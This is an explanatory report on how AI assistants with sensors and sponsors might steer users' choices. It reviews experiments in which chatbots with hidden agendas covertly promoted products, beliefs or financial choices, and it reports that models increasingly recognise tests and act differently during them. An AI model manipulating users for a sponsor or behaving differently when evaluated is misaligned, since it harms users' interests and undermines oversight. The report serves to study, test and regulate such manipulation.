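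Ads also have small effects outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where online political ads ran and found that showing them more than 1.1 million times had little effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Small effects can still matter in a close election. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It was hard to predict which ads would persuade, so testing was useful, mainly to campaigns that could afford to show the winning ads widely.

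Microtargeting, which matches ads to several characteristics of each viewer, has produced modest gains. Ben Tappin and colleagues first tested video ads about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a model that picked ads for about 5,000 more. Matching ads to one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Matching ads to more characteristics, up to four, did not make them any more effective.

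The 70% gain is relative to a small effect. If the best single ad raised support for a policy by 3 points, the targeted ads would raise it by about 5. The advantage also differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics showed no advantage over its best untargeted message.

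The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier attributes such results to evolution. People who believed whatever they were told would have been misled too often, so humans evolved ways of checking what they hear. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) calls these "open vigilance" mechanisms. They lead people to reject a message that conflicts with their beliefs, unless its source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Mercier, says he thinks people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence".

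### From one advertisement to months of conversation

A good assistant fits Mercier's exceptions. It may have earned its user's trust by being right about directions and appointments, and it can argue fluently. People's vigilance towards strangers and politicians is therefore weak evidence that they would resist an assistant they have used for a year. If the user has no opinion about insurers, the assistant's recommendation also won't conflict with an existing belief.

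*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, argues that brief contact with an untrusted source rarely changes anything important, and that personal influence has been limited by how much time people can spend on one another. An assistant removes that limit. The essay suggests comparing an assistant's influence with that of an opinionated and charismatic spouse rather than that of a campaign ad. It adds that a persuader who keeps coming back before the effect wears off doesn't have to convince someone permanently.

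A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each day's conversation moves an opinion by *e* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. After *n* days, the total shift is:

*e*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

If the daily effect *e* is half a point and the share of the shift that survives each day, *r*, is 90%, the total approaches 5 points, but if only half survives, it never exceeds 1 point. The daily effect could also shrink as the user gets used to the assistant, as happened with HeartSteps' suggestions to walk. Nobody has measured *e* or *r* for a context-aware assistant, so we don't know whether repetition would turn a small influence into a large one.

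Some opinions withstand even years of personal contact. *Risks from AI persuasion* reports that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although most Americans presumably had friends, relatives and partners with political opinions. An assistant that argued about parties every evening might do little to change its user's mind and annoy the user enough to turn it off.

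People have weaker opinions about everyday purchases, such as cafés and fitness plans, than about presidents, and they hear fewer opposing arguments. Sellers also get clearer feedback than campaigns. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company advertising widgets can see whether someone bought one, while a campaign seldom knows how a particular person voted. The political experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt that assistants will soon change people's party loyalties, but they are much weaker evidence about whether assistants can influence everyday purchases.

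## Testing whether an assistant manipulates its user

A monthly survey of users would cost an assistant's maker almost nothing, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant steers their everyday purchases. Although people know a good deal about their own decisions, they don't know what the assistant would have recommended without a sponsor, so they can't tell whether the sponsor changed the recommendation.

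### Why users' own reports are not enough

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had people exchange at least seven messages with a chatbot that offered everyday advice while secretly promoting a harmful belief. Among the 250 participants who received no warning, agreement with that belief rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100. They still rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at an average of 5.02 out of 7. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so any conversation on the topic may have caused some of the rise in agreement.

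Shoppers are no better at noticing manipulation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
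|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring how much people valued their choice would not have detected the steering, just as satisfaction ratings did not detect it in the investment experiment. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

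Users can also make the opposite mistake and call a clumsy but honest suggestion manipulative. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they could tell what people would have done without the sales pitch and did not have to rely on anyone's impressions.

### Attempts and effects

How often an assistant tries to manipulate people (its manipulative propensity) doesn't reliably predict how much it changes their decisions (its persuasive efficacy). An assistant that tries to make its user feel guilty may only irritate them, while one that always starts its suggestions with a café that pays for promotion may succeed without saying anything suspicious. Efficacy alone can't identify manipulation, because good advice also changes decisions.

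In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that detects manipulative language could predict changes in people's beliefs. They applied nine scores from earlier research to conversations between 1,035 people and a chatbot, which had a hidden agenda in some of the conversations. Only the score for general persuasiveness, rather than manipulation, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.14.

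Most benchmarks measure propensity because doing so requires no human participants. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each and used an AI judge to score 15 manipulative strategies. Four models stood out as more manipulative than the rest, and all four were highly capable. But GPT-5.4 was not in that group, even though it was more capable than three of them, so greater capability does not always mean more manipulation.

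Models that rank well in one test of manipulation may rank poorly in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six settings, from negotiations to office-style workflows, and ranked them by how often they manipulated in each. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. Instructions and incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do next, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A good score in a negotiation game is therefore weak evidence that a model would not manipulate users as a shopping assistant.

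Testers can play an assistant the same recorded evening many times, with and without a sponsor, and compare its suggestions, which they could never do with a salesperson. The comparison would reveal a bias towards the sponsor even if every sentence sounded innocent.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest study to measure both attempts at manipulation and their effects. Their definition of manipulation is based on circumventing a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment each on public policy, finance and health.

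Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer risks or demands.

The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

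- Explicit steering: the chatbot had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the chatbot had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive or invent information.
- Information cards: participants read short statements and did not talk to a chatbot.

The cards were one-sided too, so the results show only how much better or worse the chatbot did than biased material, not how it would compare with neutral information.

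Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Those who had started at the midpoint or on the chatbot's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance. Those who had started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could also make a commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and give up or risk part of a small bonus.

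The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the cards, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. A value of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
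| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the people whose beliefs could have become stronger, compared with 17% for the cards. The effect on money was smaller, with 62% staking some of their bonus after explicit steering and 52% after the cards.

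To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the user's surroundings, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, which gave the assistant a covert goal but did not ask it to manipulate.

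The rate of cues more than tripled when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, but the instruction made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Users rated the chatbot almost equally helpful with the instruction (4.24 out of 5) and without it (4.25), but slightly less balanced with it (3.50 against 3.70).

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources around them. These are only correlations. For example, a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

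The cue counts also depend on a fallible judge. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with lay raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. On a small sample of those harder cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to trust, but the exact figures are less certain.

### Why the health result was weak

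Explicit steering by the chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible participants in health and 49% in finance, so by that measure it moved more people on health. Its odds ratio for health was low because the health cards strengthened the beliefs of nearly as many people (58%). The finance cards did so for only 17%, which left the chatbot far more room to improve on them. The raw counts therefore don't suggest that people resist manipulation about their bodies.

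Akbulut and colleagues suggest that how they presented the cards may have mattered. The health cards contained reviews supposedly from a focus group, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions.

The chatbot also seems to have been worse at discussing health than finance. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5 in health and 4.06 in finance, and they found it more repetitive in health. The researchers think its safety training may have made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions. This could explain why non-explicit steering did worse than the cards. A less cautious model or less engaging cards might have produced a very different result.

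Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments even though the treatments strengthened fewer of their beliefs. A company that tested an assistant only on Americans could badly misjudge its effect elsewhere.

The most important omission for a context-aware assistant is the user's situation, since the chatbot could not tell whether a participant was tired or had company. It also communicated only by text. Each participant had one session with it, so it had no time to earn trust. The funds and supplements were fictional, and participants could lose at most a few dollars of bonus.

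Testers would also need to change the list of cues. The late-night offer contains no guilt, fear or false urgency, so a judge reading the transcript would find nothing wrong with it. To detect that kind of steering, a tester needs to know when the assistant spoke and what its sensors had picked up.

### A test that varies context and sponsorship

In a hypothetical trial of an assistant that recommends cafés, researchers randomly switch two things on or off: the assistant's access to live context, and a goal of sending customers to one chain. They then count how many people choose that chain.

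| | No sponsor's goal | Sponsor's goal | Sponsor's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Context | 34% | 48% | 14 points |

The sponsor's goal wins 6 extra customers per hundred when the assistant knows nothing about the user's situation, and 14 when it does. Context therefore adds 8 points to the sponsor's pull:

(48 − 34) − (36 − 30) = 8

A simpler trial would keep the sponsor and switch only the context on and off. The chain's share would rise from 36% to 48%, but the trial couldn't show how much of that 12-point rise was steering and how much was better service. The groups without a sponsor help to separate the two. Context raised the chain's share by 4 points there too, perhaps because the chain has branches near stations and the assistant could now tell who was in a hurry. The other 8 points appear only when the assistant is also working for the chain. If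 the company ran the simpler trial on a version without sponsors, it would find only the 4-point rise and miss the steering.

Those 8 points are still not proof of manipulation, because a sponsored assistant might use context to point out real advantages it would not otherwise have mentioned. The researchers would need to record the price, distance and noise of each café, and check whether the extra customers ended up at one that was worse for them. They could also let people change their choice for free the next day, as Salvi and colleagues did with the dollar.

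Such a trial has to be large because the result is a difference between two differences. With 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in total, the 95% confidence interval around the 8 points would run from about −0.4 to 16.4, which includes zero. The trial would need about 4,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers could get more data from fewer people by randomly choosing the condition for each suggestion, but a bad suggestion may affect how much someone trusts the assistant's later ones.

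The closest existing experiment, by Shen and colleagues, varied both a chatbot's hidden agenda and its personalisation. However, the chatbot personalised its advice using a questionnaire, so the experiment tested tailoring to a user's profile, not to live context.

### Obstacles to testing in real life

Participants who know exactly when an assistant is steering them will not behave normally, so a realistic trial has to conceal something. Shen and colleagues obtained an ethics board's approval for the deception, avoided dangerous topics and explained the hidden agenda afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues made participants pass a quiz on the explanation they were given afterwards. Even with such care, participants in the study by Smith and colleagues trusted AI assistants in general less at the end than at the start, which might be a harm or a sensible lesson.

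A trial of wearables would be harder to justify, because it would affect real purchases over weeks and the devices would pick up the voices of friends, such as Ana, who had not agreed to take part. Researchers could ask volunteers to accept that the assistant may favour some products during the next three months, without saying which or when. They could also refund any losses and exclude decisions about medicines and debt, but those exclusions would leave out the decisions in which manipulation would do the most damage.

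Most of these experiments also measured beliefs minutes after a conversation, whereas an assistant might take months to make someone dependent on its advice. Long trials lose participants, and if the people who notice the steering give up the device, the results from those who remain will make it look harmless. Researchers therefore have to follow up with the people who left.

Simulated users avoid both problems, since nobody is deceived and a month of conversation takes minutes, but they are not yet good substitutes. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Models are also weak at predicting how far people's beliefs will move. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the best model's predictions were typically off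 by 20 points out of 100, while guessing the average change for everyone would have been off by about 22. A simulated user can also write "I'm worn out" without its judgement getting worse.

Companies that make assistants already have records of real use. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that fewer than one in a thousand showed severe signs that they could distort the user's view of reality. Outside researchers could not have measured something so rare without the company's help. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so the researchers could not follow one person for months. They could also seldom tell from the logs what people did next.

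An outside auditor would need more than transcripts to test a wearable assistant for manipulation. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. In the café example, the auditor would also need the sensor readings from the moment of the recommendation and a record of the options the assistant left out.

### What developers test and publish

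Google has published the most detailed threshold for harmful manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was adding harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025), and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed it alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as part of this work.

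Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve it before the model's public release. Google may consider whether rival models on the market are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. It calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because it expects such harm to develop slowly and society to have ways of defending itself.

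Other developers' published tests are less comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos 5.1 model could run an influence campaign by itself. A "helpful-only" version, which developers use to see what a model can do without its usual refusals, scored in the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

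These thresholds are meant for large-scale propaganda or fraud. Google's threshold covers misuse by "threat actors", which would not normally include an assistant's maker taking commission from a café. Google says its other policies deal with less severe risks. Testing a model before release also can't show what an assistant will do once its maker has added sensors, a memory and a list of paying partners. The finished product needs its own test, which could use the four café groups.

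Even that test could mislead if the assistant recognised it as a test and behaved differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. A context-aware assistant would have more clues than a chatbot, since a supermarket scene staged with two actors sounds different from a user's everyday life. Testers could make tests harder to recognise by using recordings from volunteers' ordinary days, or by running random checks on assistants already in use.

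## Disclosure, consent and legal limits

Proposed protections range from a spoken label to a legal duty of loyalty, and each would prevent some kinds of steering but not others. Random checks might reveal that an assistant favours its sponsors, but they would do little for users unless someone could make the company stop. The hardest case for most of these protections is an assistant that offers a yearly plan late at night, when it senses that the user is tired. The user could know about the sensing, have agreed to it, and still buy the plan because they were tired.

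### Telling the user

An assistant could tell its user that it is software, that a sponsor is paying, that its sensors are on, or that a sensor reading changed what it just said. Naming the sponsor would reveal what was hidden in the paid lunch tip. The late-night offer would require a disclosure closer to "I waited until you were tired to mention this", which sellers are unlikely to make voluntarily.

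Labels seem to change what people think of a message more than what they do with it. *Sensed but Not Told* reviews earlier experiments in which disclosing that AI had produced content often changed how people evaluated it, but less often changed whether they selected or shared it. Labels on synthetic social media posts changed beliefs about AI's involvement but had little effect on engagement. Disclosing that a language model had modified a news story made readers trust it slightly more and did not make it seem less fair. These experiments tested disclosure of who wrote a message, but knowing who paid for it may matter more to a buyer. Warnings about tailored political ads are a closer comparison, and those ads kept their advantage over untailored ones despite the warnings.

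Disclosing only the sponsor's name also omits the fact the user most needs, which is what the assistant would have recommended without the payment. A user who hears that the South café pays for customers can give the recommendation less weight, but doesn't learn that the North café exists. It would be far more useful for the assistant to say, "South pays us, and without the payment I'd have said North."

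Rosenberg wants virtual products in a wearer's surroundings to glow or shimmer, and simulated salespeople to look different from real ones and announce their sponsor. This would immediately expose the simulated couple in the coffeehouse. But a blind user could not see the glow and would have to hear every label in full, possibly over traffic. Labeling only paid suggestions would reduce that burden, since directions to a pedestrian crossing are rarely sponsored.

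People in the pulse-and-pupil experiment were told about the sensing, but this didn't show them how it had affected the replies. In one of the later conversations, they believed the chatbot was receiving their signals when it wasn't. Users therefore can't check that sensing is off just by talking to an assistant. The researchers recommend letting users inspect how their signals change the replies, and offering a mode that doesn't use those signals.

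Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor way to inspect it, because the model may produce a plausible story rather than the actual cause. The assistant could instead answer twice, with and without the sensor readings, and show the user both versions. At 11 p.m., the version with sensor readings might suggest a yearly plan that the other version leaves out. Replies vary from run to run, so a fair comparison would take several runs, which is too slow for a warning about a kerb but reasonable before a large purchase.

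### Asking for consent

Most people consent once, when they set up a device. A camera that sends one picture a second for half an hour a day produces 657,000 pictures a year. That single consent would cover all of them, along with anything the company later learns to infer from them.

EU data protection law requires consent to be specific, informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A user's agreement to "personalised suggestions" is weak evidence that they agreed to receive offers when the assistant senses they are exhausted. But companies don't always need consent, because the law also lets them process some data to fulfil a contract or pursue a legitimate interest.

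If an assistant that makes 300 suggestions a month had to ask for consent each time, it would ask about ten times a day, and people would soon say yes without listening. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes how this happened with cookies. Companies made consent requests difficult to get through, and the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy regulation.

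A better arrangement would separate the permissions to sense, to remember and to sell, and let only the permission to sell expire, perhaps after three months. If all three expired together, a heart patient could stop getting her walking prompts without noticing, and a blind user's camera could stop describing the street.

Ana, the friend in the supermarket, never set anything up. EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath was not exempt. Wearers who film in the street may therefore have duties to passers-by, and a company that uses the recordings for its own purposes also has duties. In the United States, federal wiretapping law generally lets one participant record a conversation, while California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential.

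Even if Ana agrees to be recorded, she hasn't agreed to let a charity use her presence to pressure her friend. Asking her at the table wouldn't settle this, because it's awkward to refuse in front of others. If the assistant discarded everything it learned about other people, a blind wearer couldn't ask who had just come in. The assistant could instead describe the visitor and then delete the description, which would keep most of the benefit.

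### Limiting data, sponsors and feedback

Rosenberg accepts that AI glasses have to monitor where wearers go and what they do, but argues that companies don't need to keep this information and shouldn't be allowed to. Deleting it would stop an assistant from learning over months which appeals work on its user. The assistant could still exploit what it senses in the moment, for example by making an offer late at night when it detects the user yawning.

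An assistant that deletes its data every midnight can't tell a heart patient that she is walking less than last month, or remind a blind user where he left his cane the day before. Deletion also destroys the sensor readings that an auditor would need. One compromise is to keep an encrypted log on the user's own device and let the user choose whether to hand the log over.

Like Meta's sealed processing, on-device processing would improve privacy but would not change whose interests the assistant serves. The smaller models that run on a device may also make more mistakes, which matters to a blind user who relies on the assistant to read a medicine label.

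Keeping context away from sponsors is a more direct remedy. In the invented café trial, live context raised the sponsor's influence from 6 points to 14, so complete separation would bring it back down to 6. The rule would have to cover both the data the company passes on and how it selects offers, since the company could charge sponsors for reaching "tired people near a supermarket" without naming any of them. Users would lose some welcome discounts, and free plans would earn less. The rule would also need an exception for aims that users have chosen themselves, because a hospital that pays for walking prompts is a sponsor too, and its prompts work only if they respond to inactivity.

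Rosenberg's main proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which an AI optimises its influence on a person. An essay for CEPA words the ban broadly enough to cover using people's verbal as well as emotional reactions to persuade them. Read literally, it would stop a shop's chatbot from responding when a customer said a coat was too expensive. It could also stop a navigation aid from urging a blind pedestrian to wait after hearing them hesitate. Rosenberg has since suggested exempting some loops that users ask for, which helps with the navigation aid but not with the shop's chatbot.

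A narrower ban could cover only the use of bodily and emotional reactions for an aim the user didn't choose. It would still allow the late-night offer if the assistant made it once and never adjusted it. Rosenberg would also forbid conversational agents to copy a user's face, voice or mannerisms. That would prevent an AI salesperson from having a hint of the customer's features, but it would also rule out Mirai, whose wearers choose to hear advice in their own voice.

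A duty of loyalty would apply to the result instead of the technique. The maker would have to put the user's interests ahead of its own and its partners', as a lawyer must for a client. In the café formula, the duty would require *w* to be zero, whether the bias worked through ordering, omission or timing. Deciding what a user's interests are would be difficult. A maker that feared lawsuits might refuse to help someone order a third takeaway, or withhold a description of a steep path from a blind walker for safety's sake. Following the user's instructions first would avoid much of this paternalism. Enforcing the duty would also require regular audits, because users rarely notice a bias of one point.

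### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It added prohibitions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* shows no change to the rules on manipulation.

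The main rule, Article 5(1)(a), applies only when all of its several conditions are met. Two invented cases show how they work. In the first, a user follows an assistant's paid recommendation to a café where lunch costs €10 more than at the one the assistant would otherwise have suggested. In the second, a user's partner has just moved out. The assistant hears crying, waits until one in the morning and suggests a €15,000 loan for "a fresh start". The lender pays commission on the loan. At 20% interest over five years, the user, who takes home €1,900 a month, would repay about €397 a month, or nearly €24,000 in total.

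| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Paid tip | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguably, because it hides the commission | Probably, because it waits for distress |
| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since the user can still judge the café | Probably |
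| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes | Yes, if they would have refused when calm |
| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | No | Probably |
| Outcome | Outside the ban | Probably unlawful |

According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the test in the Commission's guidelines is whether there is a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. A regulator would therefore not have to prove what the borrower was thinking. An experiment in which people accepted such loans when upset and refused them when calm would be good evidence of the link. The guidelines, which the Commission published in February 2025, are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

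Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique. The act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives people living in extreme poverty as an example. Heartbreak and exhaustion are not listed, so the rule would fit the loan much better if the borrower were also living in extreme poverty.

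The harm condition excludes much of what a sponsored assistant is likely to do, including the £20 donation made out of embarrassment and probably the yearly fitness plan. If a million people each lost €10 on a paid tip, the total would be €10 million, but none of them would have suffered much. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", which might allow a regulator to add up small losses, though that argument would be weak. The argument is stronger for repeated losses to one person, because the preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. Three such tips a week would cost one user €1,560 a year. The condition also excludes what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, since a person whose judgement the assistant bypassed has no claim under Article 5 if nothing bad was likely to follow.

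Without a harm threshold, Article 5's ban and its enormous fines could apply to a flattering shop assistant's software or a badly timed coupon. Under *Recital 29*, common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. A high threshold also lets regulators concentrate on ruinous debts rather than small losses such as the price of a lunch. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* makes clear that the act leaves other law in force, so a practice that escapes Article 5 can still be illegal. The threshold is therefore defensible only if some other law covers the smaller losses.

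Under the guidelines, chatbot makers should also build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release. The guidelines exempt research into how people respond to deceptive AI, but not testing in real-world conditions. Researchers who ran the café trial with a working product would have to comply with Article 5.

### European rules with a lower threshold

Consumer law already covers paid recommendations better than the AI Act does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits hiding a message's commercial purpose if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even without significant harm. It also prohibits undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. This second rule fits cases where a user asks the assistant for something, such as a quiet café. An unprompted recommendation doesn't answer a search, so the general rule on hidden commercial purpose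 would have to cover it.

The Digital Services Act is less helpful because its Article 25 prohibits manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, which the act defines as services that spread users' content to the public. An assistant that speaks privately through an earbud probably falls outside that definition. Data protection law gives people an absolute right to stop a company using their personal data for direct marketing, but they can only object if they know about the use.

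Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Makers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Neither duty requires makers to disclose a sponsor. Deployers of emotion recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them, but private individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes are exempt from this duty. If Ana's friend is the only deployer, nobody has to tell Ana that the glasses are inferring her emotions from her face.

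On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The article would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act and, again, would not require significant harm. If "online interface" includes a voice assistant's software, this could become Europe's main rule against the late-night offer.

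The proposal is more cautious elsewhere. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health, but it omits the broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which was part of the Commission's preferred option. The new test of vulnerability mentions disability, age, credulity and any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A bereavement would presumably qualify under the test, but tiredness after a day of meetings probably would not. Domínguez de Olazábal nevertheless lists exhaustion among the states that change how people respond to commercial pressure.

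The proposal would also treat a user's choice to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A companion app that made users feel guilty about leaving could then break the law without selling them anything. Companies would mainly have to let users turn off addictive features, which include some AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because that would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will defend manipulation by pointing out that users could have turned the features off.

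Under the proposed rules, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. But Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force. The EU KIDS Act is also only a proposal so far. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would cover general chatbots as well as AI companions, but it would not protect an adult who had grown attached to an assistant in an earbud.

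### The United States and China

In the United States, the main federal tool is a general ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and a secret commission on a recommendation could well qualify. Unfairness is harder to prove because it requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unlike the harm condition in Article 5, the substantial injury requirement can be met by a small loss to each of many people, so the million €10 lunches might count.

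State laws on chatbots mostly require them to disclose that they are not human. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's companion law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders for minors at least every three hours. It exempts simple voice assistants on stand-alone speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations. An assistant with a long memory might sustain one and therefore not qualify.

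Utah has come closest to keeping what an assistant learns about a person out of advertising. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to label advertisements and disclose sponsorship. It also forbids using what a person tells the chatbot to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A chatbot could not, for example, show someone a mattress advertisement because they said they couldn't sleep. The law applies only to mental health chatbots, so it would not cover the same remark made to an assistant in a pair of glasses.

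China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, whether or not this caused significant harm. Services also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and give them an easy way to leave. A companion that grabbed a departing user's arm, even in role-play, would have been hard to reconcile with the exit requirement.
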